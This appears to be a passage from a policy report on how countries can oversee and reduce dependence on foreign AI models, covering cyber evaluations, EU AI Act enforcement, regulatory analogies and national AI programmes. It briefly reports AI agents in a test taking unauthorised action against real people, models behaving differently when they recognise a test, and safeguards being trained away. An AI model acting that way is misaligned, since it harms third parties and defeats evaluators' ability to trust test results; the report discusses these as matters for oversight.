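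Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles, as the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities shows. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on a public set of 41 tasks and a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. On a set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so the result suggests more danger to small, badly protected companies than to well-run ones. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards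 did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The agencies published these results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They said the way the model was hosted had limited the tests they could run. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a licence that lets others run Kimi K3 on their own infrastructure. A Portuguese or Kenyan institute could now run the missing tests without asking Moonshot, try to remove the safeguards, and keep a copy of this version to compare with later ones.

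The state would still need equipment and skilled staff. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Individual tests can be cheap by comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British figures from March 2026 that put the cost of a full attempt at a realistic simulated attack at about £65. But tests can be dangerous. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

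A model's published weights don't include the developer's records of training, failed safety tests or incidents. Publishing weights also makes enforcement harder, since a regulator can't recall files that people have already copied. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. EU law requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the requirement had little effect once users could copy DeepSeek's weights from one another.

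### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act gives regulators legal powers, whereas AISI and METR rely mostly on agreements. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

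According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers can be fined for misleading answers, which gives the AI Office leverage that a voluntary evaluator lacks.

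On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The known enforcement so far consists of requests and questions, and the Commission has not announced a fine or a recall.

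The EU's AI Office could take years to fine a company. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could not escape a fine by delaying the case. But a provider may retire a model version within a year or two, so the fine might come long after the model had gone. To prevent harm in the meantime, the office would need to use its power to restrict access.

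The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers. IAPP cites a Politico report that officials there thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis. CEPS argued in June that the Office needed to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers said. An independent scientific panel now advises the Office, but a few outside experts can't replace a permanent testing team.

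Voluntary arrangements can provide more access than the law does. AISI saw Fable 5 before its release, and METR has access that no public authority is known to have. Legal powers, however, still apply after a quarrel with the company, though they offer less protection against the company's government. If the United States prohibited Anthropic from giving Europeans a model, the Commission could fine Anthropic for withholding it but would not get the model.

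### Would a provider rather pay, comply or leave?

An order works only if the provider would lose more by ignoring it than by obeying. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion a year, so the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If 20 percent of that turnover comes from the EU, the fine equals less than two months of EU sales. The provider would rather pay than leave, and might even treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the EU market would cost it far more.

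A country that accounts for 1 percent of a provider's turnover could copy the EU's law, but the maximum fine would equal three years of the provider's sales there. The provider might leave rather than pay. A small country can threaten a smaller fine, act jointly with other countries, or hope that the provider applies the changes it makes for the EU everywhere.

Banning a model also hurts the country that bans it, because its users lose as much as they would if the model were cut off from abroad for the same length of time. The ban is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Providers know this, so they are more likely to believe a threat to ban their model when users have a good alternative. Heavy dependence therefore weakens oversight even where the law is strong.

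The American government can also use trade pressure to discourage other countries from enforcing their rules. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU was better able to resist. That September it fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. The Commission had reportedly delayed the decision because its own trade commissioner objected, so the pressure seems to have had some effect. Neither dispute concerned AI models, but they suggest that a jurisdiction with a large market can enforce its rules if it is willing to risk retaliation. The EU has not yet had to decide whether to take that risk over a model that its companies badly need.

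### Why it is easier with aircraft and medicines

Many countries allow foreign aircraft and medicines, and regulators sometimes catch dangers that the makers missed. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative from West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had not developed the drug, but she saw that the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more. The law at the time allowed the company to begin sales unless the FDA objected within 60 days. While Kelsey held up the application, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

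Kelsey's case is a strong objection to the idea that only countries with frontier developers can oversee AI. She needed training in medicine and pharmacology, but she didn't need to have invented a sedative. An AI regulator could likewise learn to find gaps in a safety report without having trained a frontier model.

However, Kelsey also had powers and records that most AI regulators lack. The company had to submit its evidence before selling the drug, and the FDA could refuse approval if it had doubts. The AI Act does not require approval before release, so the AI Office may have to find a model's problems after its launch. Drug regulators also inspect foreign factories and can block their products. In 2008, the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 medicines from two Indian plants run by the drugmaker Ranbaxy. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's presence at Anthropic, which Anthropic arranged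 voluntarily.

AI also lacks settled test standards. Government AI evaluators were still working out best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI. A drug trial, by contrast, can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, using measures agreed in advance. AI products change faster too. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of launch, whereas an aircraft maker needs approval for a significant design change.

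Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015 after American regulators refused to approve its next models. Outsiders could hold a foreign manufacturer to account because they could test its cars in ordinary use and keep new models off the market. An AI regulator could copy the testing by checking how a model behaves in real offices, but rare failures would be much harder to find than exhaust fumes.

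The comparison is also limited because the United States makes plenty of medicines and cars, so its regulators can hire people who know those industries. Countries without such industries often rely on the decisions of larger regulators instead of repeating all the work. They could do the same with AI if a body such as AISI shared its full results and had a right to the evidence it needed. At present, AISI depends on companies for access to closed models, so a country that relied on AISI would depend on them too.

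### When regulators let others do the judging

Relying on someone else's judgement is risky if nobody can tell when that judgement is wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let selected Boeing employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. This saved money and made use of Boeing's expertise. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

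A 2019 review by American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. The FAA had the power to refuse approval but knew too little about MCAS to see why it should.

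This shows that a regulator needs enough people of its own to decide what to delegate and to question the answers it gets back. It does not prove that delegation always destroys expertise. Flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated some of its work, and the review did not measure whether FAA engineers had lost skills.

Europe's aviation regulator had the staff to carry out its own review and test flights after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and it did so before clearing the aircraft to return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. It could draw on expertise in a region that builds Airbus aircraft. A smaller country would have found it hard to repeat this work, but could still have kept the aircraft grounded until a regulator it trusted was satisfied.

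AI regulators will be tempted to delegate oversight to companies and specialist evaluators, who know more than they do. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Yet it names Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also helps clients adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. A ministry that hired such a firm would need someone who could spot the conflict of interest, request missing tests and understand the response. If it had let its last specialists leave because consultants seemed cheaper, it might approve an inadequate report.

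## What have national AI programmes bought?

Governments that want to rely less on foreign AI have mostly bought infrastructure such as data centres. CNAS lists 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China in the August 2026 version of its index. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of them, models 32 percent and data collections 9 percent. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 67 countries now have at least one project, up from 16 in 2023, but 40 percent of them have only one.

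### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if the government treats domestic AI as a national interest, has committed itself in a document such as a law or contract, and contributes something such as money, land or computer time. If the budget is public, the method note for the first version sets a minimum government contribution of $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The computers must be in the country or its region. The index doesn't count a ministry that only buys ChatGPT accounts.

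These minimums are low, so the number of projects is a poor measure of a country's capacity. A $4.2 million computer cluster at the University of Cape Town and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud each count as one project.

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. But these totals combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because governments' documents often don't distinguish between them. If a government plans to spend 1 billion, signs contracts for 300 million and has paid 50 million, the total may include the whole billion. A project can also enter the index as "announced" before anyone has asked for bids.

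More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half therefore have a known American partner, and the true share is probably higher. The entry for South Korea's A.X K1, for example, lists only Korean partners, although it also records that the model was trained on Nvidia chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, but some of these may have foreign suppliers that were not disclosed.

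### South Korea's contest

South Korea ran its programme as a contest. In June 2025 the government set out to develop a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams, supported them with chips and grants, and eliminated some at each stage.

SK Telecom's first entry was A.X K1, which it trained on chips it had bought. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists aims that include reducing reliance on foreign models and helping Korean industry, government and universities adopt AI. The successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion weights and took about 70 days to train on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It was trained on less text than A.X K1 but scored higher on all the tests, on some by over 30 percentage points. Newer chips helped, but the team had probably also learned from its first attempt, as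 supporters of infant industries would hope.

Some of the progress came from abroad. SK Telecom adopted a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reduces the computing resources needed to process long documents. Its largest source of English web text was an Nvidia dataset, and it used other developers' open models to generate some of its training data. DeepSeek and Nvidia can't take back a published method or a downloaded dataset, so relying on these carries little risk. Relying on Nvidia's chips is riskier because SK Telecom will need more of them for later models.

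Four teams reached the second evaluation in August 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The contest's own scores come from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026), a report by the Korean news site iNews24.

| Team and model | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
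|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, yet the Korean government eliminated it. Officials said it was less usable and less widely applicable than the other contenders (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The government was using a single ranking to pursue two aims, matching the frontier and getting Korean companies to use Korean AI. Eliminating Motif 3 makes little sense for the first aim but is defensible for the second, since SK Telecom already uses its model in large commercial services and Upstage has connected its own to the web portal Daum.

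None of the four was close to the 95 percent target. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in the autumn, which puts the target at about 55. The index may have changed slightly since August, but A.X K2 was 20 points short.

The Korean models do better at Korean office work. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows Upstage's model roughly matching a DeepSeek model more than six times its size on such tasks. It scored 86.8, up from 3.4 for the previous version.

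But a Korean developer doesn't automatically have an advantage in Korean. Researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas. The gap ranged from 3.7 percentage points in basic science to 23.6 in common-sense reasoning, according to *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, iNews24, 2026). The Korean models tested were older than the contest entries, so the results don't show what the contest achieved.

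The Korean government has acknowledged that its original target has become harder to reach (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but it will focus more on models for particular industries. A separate frontier project is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, which companies must match. About 83 percent of the public money, 3.9 trillion won, would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's American-designed Vera Rubin chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) describes the investment as proposed, so it has not bought anything yet.

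Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone would use the contest's models once Korea had a frontier model. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports the science minister Bae Kyung-hoon's argument that many industries need models that are cheaper, faster or more specialised. Bae's argument seems stronger, partly because the frontier project might fail. The contest also appears to have increased the number of skilled people, which would help either project.

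### Switzerland's public model

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. They published its training data and code as well as its weights so that others could check how they had made it. They never meant it to lead the rankings. Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

| Model | Weights | Chips used | Chip-hours | Training text (tokens) |
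|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 1,024–1,536 Nvidia H200s | 1.8–2.7 million | about 10 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 512 Nvidia B200s | 0.9 million | about 8.5 trillion |
| Apertus (larger version) | 70 billion | up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | about 6 million | 15 trillion |

Apertus has far fewer weights than the Korean models but took more chip-hours to train. One reason is that it uses all 70 billion weights for every token, while the Korean models use only 33 billion per token. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the main training run would have cost about $18 million for Apertus and $3 million for A.X K2, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Training a large model behind the frontier can therefore cost much less than South Korea's new project.

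CNAS reports that the Canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton needs accurate translations and has to keep the documents on machines it controls, but it doesn't need a translation model that can also write software or prove theorems.

Llama Scout is also open-weight, so the canton could have kept its documents private with an American model too. Apertus gave it better translations, training data that officials could inspect, and developers nearby who could answer questions. To judge whether these benefits justified the cost of training a new model, the canton would also need to compare Apertus with newer open-weight models and specialised translation software.

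### India's subsidised chips

India has spent much of its AI programme's money on giving developers cheaper access to chips. In 2024 the government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The next year it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. Running continuously, those chips would provide about 18 million chip-hours, three times as many as Apertus needed.

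In February 2026, less than a year after adapting a model from the French company Mistral, Sarvam presented models it had trained from scratch, the largest with 105 billion weights. This progress fits the view that imported AI can help build domestic capacity, although Sarvam also had a great deal of public help.

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Sarvam promises voice assistants that understand Indian languages and dialects and process speech on Indian servers. A general ranking of models is weak evidence of whether Sarvam has succeeded. Better evidence would be how often the assistant misunderstands Tamil-speaking callers, how many people keep using it, and whether a foreign assistant does better at the same price.

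India now has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The four infrastructure programmes it added in the first half of 2026 will probably increase its purchases of foreign chips. These programmes could meet one of India's aims by giving its developers computers they could not otherwise afford, but India would still depend on foreign chips.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

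The European Union's AI factories are public supercomputing centres that also offer training and advice. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19. One of them, Spain's 1HealthAI, has a budget of $97 million to provide computing power for health research and related fields. CNAS lists it as still in development and has no information about its chips.

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which hosts an AI factory, opened in September 2025. It cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A small German company that gets time on JUPITER can run experiments it could not otherwise afford. European officials decide who may use the machine, but they will still have to buy from a foreign company when they replace the chips.

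The planned gigafactories would be much larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund would provide about €40,000 per chip. South Korea has budgeted about $290,000 for each of its new Nvidia chips, a figure that probably includes servers and other equipment. The EU might buy cheaper chips, but at close to the Korean price, private investors would have to pay for most of the project. They would want customers who could pay enough for them to recover their investment, which might leave less computing capacity for universities and small companies.

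In November 2025, President Macron asked the EU to apply "sovereignty criteria" when it selects the gigafactories, according to CSET. Such criteria could favour European operators and cloud software, but Europe has no rival to Nvidia's best chips. If an American cloud company operated a gigafactory, Europe would have more computing power on its territory but might not have any more control over it.

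### Does Mistral make Europe less dependent?

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, sells access to its models and publishes the weights of some of them. The Dutch company ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral for €1.3 billion in September 2025. Nvidia and American venture-capital firms also own shares. Mistral's customers include the French armed forces ministry, the bank BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM.

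Mistral is building data centres in Europe with Nvidia and European partners, which should make it less dependent on American cloud companies. But the United States could slow the company down by restricting chip exports.

Several governments have used Mistral's open-weight models as a starting point for their own. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts six such projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. None began between March and December 2025, when European governments increasingly trained models from scratch. In August 2026, Mistral was still tied with Google's Gemma as the second most common base in the CNAS index, behind Meta's Llama.

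Mistral's models are well behind the frontier. Motif 3's score of 47 in August 2026 was the highest from outside the United States and China, so every Mistral model must have scored lower. A bank may therefore still need an American model to find subtle flaws in its software, but perhaps not to summarise customer letters.

A weaker model can also be a useful fallback. In the earlier bargaining example, a Mistral model worth 60, with no switching costs, would lower the price of the American model from 50 to 20. Mistral is also based outside both producer states.

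### What American companies sell as sovereignty

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford HAI surveyed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. HAI has received money from the first four companies, and one of the researchers consults for Google. Their survey is nevertheless fairly critical, and they conclude that these products often rearrange dependence rather than end it.

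| Product | What it protects against | What the buyer still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory run by a local company | A foreign cloud company reading data or closing an account | Nvidia's chips and software |
| American-run cloud with extra controls | The cloud company reading protected data | The cloud company, which must obey American orders |
| Local company running American cloud software | Many foreign demands for data | Software and updates from the American company |
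| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Reliance on Amazon's systems and staff outside Europe | Amazon, which owns it |
| Cloud disconnected from the provider's network | Most remote shutdowns | Updates, spare parts and skilled local staff |
| OpenAI for Countries | Poor fit with local needs and, in some projects, data leaving the country | OpenAI's models, which the buyer can't inspect or keep |

The buyer of an Nvidia AI factory may face the greatest risk before delivery. Kazakhstan had to wait for its first supercomputer because of American controls on chip exports. An export order can't easily stop machines that are already running, but a buyer who later wants chips from AMD or Intel may have to rewrite a lot of software.

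France has two clouds of the third kind. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, runs Microsoft's. Both clouds make it harder for American authorities to obtain French data through Google or Microsoft. Amazon's European cloud has only EU-based staff and is separate from the company's other systems, but the survey considers its legal protection weaker because Amazon owns it.

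Disconnected clouds offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off, so governments use them mainly for defence and other essential services. The survey raises doubts about how disconnected some of them are. Even a well-isolated system may become less secure without software updates. It also needs a model, such as an open-weight one, that the customer can keep running without contacting the provider.

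OpenAI for Countries has 18 projects, six of which cover only education. Some of the 18 include data centres in the partner country. Governments without enough money may offer data instead, as Iceland did in an agreement to help preserve its language. Partners also depend on OpenAI's commercial plans. In 2026 OpenAI shelved its data-centre project in Britain without being ordered to by the US government.

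## What can a country do without training a frontier model?

Few countries can justify the cost of training a frontier model, and a country that buys a "sovereign" cloud from an American company still depends on that company. A country can limit the harm from losing access to a foreign model more cheaply by using several foreign providers, keeping an open-weight model on its own computers, negotiating guaranteed access, sharing computers with its neighbours, or controlling something that AI companies need.

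Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computers for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost under $10 million, and testing models and training specialists would cost tens of millions a year. These estimates are only precise enough to distinguish millions of dollars from billions. The other costs in the table are judgements.

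| Option | Cost | Risk it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several foreign providers | Extra software work and testing | One provider fails, raises prices or retires a model | One government may control them all |
| Stored open weights on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of foreign services | The model is weaker and ages |
| Guaranteed-access agreement | Little money, but perhaps concessions | A cut-off without warning | The stronger side can break it |
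| Pooled regional capacity | A share of a larger sum | Costs too high for one country | Members may all need it at once |
| Strong position in the supply chain | Billions over decades, unless it already exists | A supplier thinks it can cut off access at no cost to itself | Few countries have one, and using it is costly |

Using several providers helps only if they are independent of each other. In June 2026, customers who reached Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic rather than the platforms. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, with an open-weight model as a fallback. Also in June, the White House similarly told its own national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers.

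An access agreement could state when the supplier's government may restrict a model, require that government to consult allies first, and exempt users such as hospitals. Even a country with plenty of computers might want such an agreement. Britain's public AI computing power grew roughly tenfold within a year of January 2025, but the June order still cut off British users. However, the American government is unlikely to give up its right to act in an emergency, and a court could take longer to enforce the agreement than the cut-off lasts.

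Ten countries that pool a reserve of computers would save less than it seems. An American order would probably cut off all ten at once, so the reserve would have to be large enough for everyone, whereas a smaller one would do if they lost access at different times. They would save more by sharing the people who test models and prepare them for use, since one team can do that work for all ten.

A strong position in the supply chain, such as the one the Netherlands has through ASML, takes decades to build. A country that already has one could use it to negotiate an access agreement, which would be less risky than waiting for a cut-off and then retaliating.

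### How much is a fallback worth?

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of losing access to American models for 18 days, and each day would cost it $50 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × 18 × $50 million = $90 million a year. A fallback that prevents 80 percent of the loss is worth up to $72 million a year. The next table varies the chance and length of a cut-off.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | 3 days | 18 days | 90 days |
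|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 million | $14.4 million | $72 million |
| 10% | $12 million | $72 million | $360 million |
| 20% | $24 million | $144 million | $720 million |

A fallback with $150 million of computers that last five years, and $20 million a year in staff and electricity, would cost $50 million a year before interest. It would pay for itself against an 18-day cut-off if the chance of one each year is above about 7 percent. At a 2 percent chance, the cut-off would have to last at least 63 days for the fallback to pay for itself. A government that prepares only for a repeat of June 2026 could miss most of the risk, because a rare but long cut-off can cost as much per year on average as a more common short one.

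The loss of $50 million a day is the most questionable number, since it should count only what people lose after switching to whatever still works. In June, that loss was probably very small for most countries. During a long cut-off, the daily loss could also fall as offices find other ways to work, or rise as small firms run out of money.

The fallback's value also depends on how quickly staff can switch to it. Suppose it prevents 85 percent of the loss once it is running. If staff need one day to start it, it prevents about 80 percent of the loss from an 18-day cut-off. If nobody has practised and the switch takes ten days, it prevents only 38 percent, and its value falls from $72 million to $34 million a year. Ten days' notice would make up for the delay, so a promise of notice is worth having even if the supplier's government won't guarantee access.

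### How to prepare a fallback

A government can first rank its services by how soon an interruption would do harm. If ambulance dispatchers use AI to translate emergency calls, they need a replacement within minutes. A benefits office might manage without AI for three days, and a tourism board for months. Some services can go back to having people do the work if enough staff still know how.

The government should store the weights itself for services that need a fallback, because a foreign hosting service could close too. It should also keep the software that runs the model, the instructions each service gives the model, and past cases with known answers for checking the model's work. A second copy abroad would protect against loss in a war or disaster. Estonia already keeps backups of important government data in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that remains under Estonian control.

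Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 AI chips. Renting that many at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $1.7 million a year. That covers one running copy of the model, and a busy government might need dozens.

The country should reserve these chips before a crisis. In July 2026, Moonshot had so little spare computing power that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If American models became unavailable, many countries would look for chips in the same week. To avoid leaving the reserve idle, a government could let universities use it if they agree to give it up in an emergency.

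Staff then need to test the switch to the fallback with real work, for example by disconnecting the foreign service for an afternoon. The fallback might write dates in a different format, which could break a payment system. Sending it a small share of everyday work would reveal such problems early, keep engineers in practice, and give them a reason to stay.

### Which tasks can a weaker model do?

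A weaker model is usually good enough for short tasks that people can check, such as sorting letters, summarising meetings and translating routine documents. Woodward and Rogoyski add security tasks such as reviewing code, sorting through system logs and deciding which software updates are most urgent.

Long tasks are harder because mistakes accumulate. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of steps right and another gets 97 percent. If sorting a letter takes one step, the second model makes two more mistakes per hundred letters. But if a programming job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model succeeds 61 percent of the time and the second only 22 percent. Real models can catch some of their own mistakes, but a small difference in test scores can still lead to a large difference in finished work.

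A fallback is also less useful when the user's adversaries or competitors have a better model, as hackers attacking a bank might. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity" for this reason. A software exporter has the same problem if its foreign rivals still have the best tools.

Open models become suitable for more tasks as they improve. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If a country starts using AI for these tasks, its old fallback may no longer cover the work it most needs to protect.

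### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, and the first closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, did so 93 days before 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

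The gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards. A stored model falls behind in the same way. If a government takes four months to test and install a new model and replaces it once a year, its fallback is about six months behind when it enters service and 18 months behind when it is retired.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based its estimate on GLM-5.3, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap seems to be narrowing but is still larger than Raschka's general figure.

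Published scores may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, possibly because developers prepare for questions they can see. A government choosing a fallback would learn more by testing models on a few hundred of its own past cases.

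### Removable safeguards and Chinese origins

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some models refuse very little to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

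This is a strong argument against releasing such models but a weaker one against storing them, because attackers can download the file whether or not a health ministry has a copy. The ministry still has to protect its own system from misuse by employees or intruders. It can restrict who uses the model, log requests and add its own filters. Removable safeguards can also help defenders, because Anthropic's stricter filter on Fable 5 also blocked some harmless programming requests.

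The best open models are Chinese, which raises other problems. A model running on a disconnected Kenyan server can't send data to China, but its answers may still reflect its training. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. This matters more for briefing diplomats about Taiwan than for sorting medical appointments. A model could also contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. A government might therefore use Ergo or a Mistral model for its most sensitive work and accept lower performance.

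### Could China or the United States close this option?

The Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights, and Webster argues that it has not decided how to balance openness against control. The government discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

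On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology that developers have already made open source, and that public comments are due by 15 November.

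The proposal has not ended open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the comment period, although the model has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

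However, the draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models online, while giving Beijing more control over whether they can run those models on their own servers. If Beijing stopped them from doing so, dependent states could still buy online access to Chinese AI, but Beijing could later cut it off.

The United States might also restrict Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports from July 2026 that it was considering this. A group representing 179 founders and companies and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral objected, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued to policymakers for restrictions. An American restriction could remove Chinese models from American clouds and download sites, and Washington could ask other countries to adopt the same restriction in return for chips.

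If all new releases stopped, a country with a stored model could keep using it, but the model would fall further behind every month.

### What did Europe get from Galileo?

Europe has already paid for an alternative to a free American service. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 and had spent about €10 billion on it by the time it began offering services in December 2016. For 2021–2027, the EU budgeted another €9 billion for Galileo and a related system, or slightly under €3 per resident per year.

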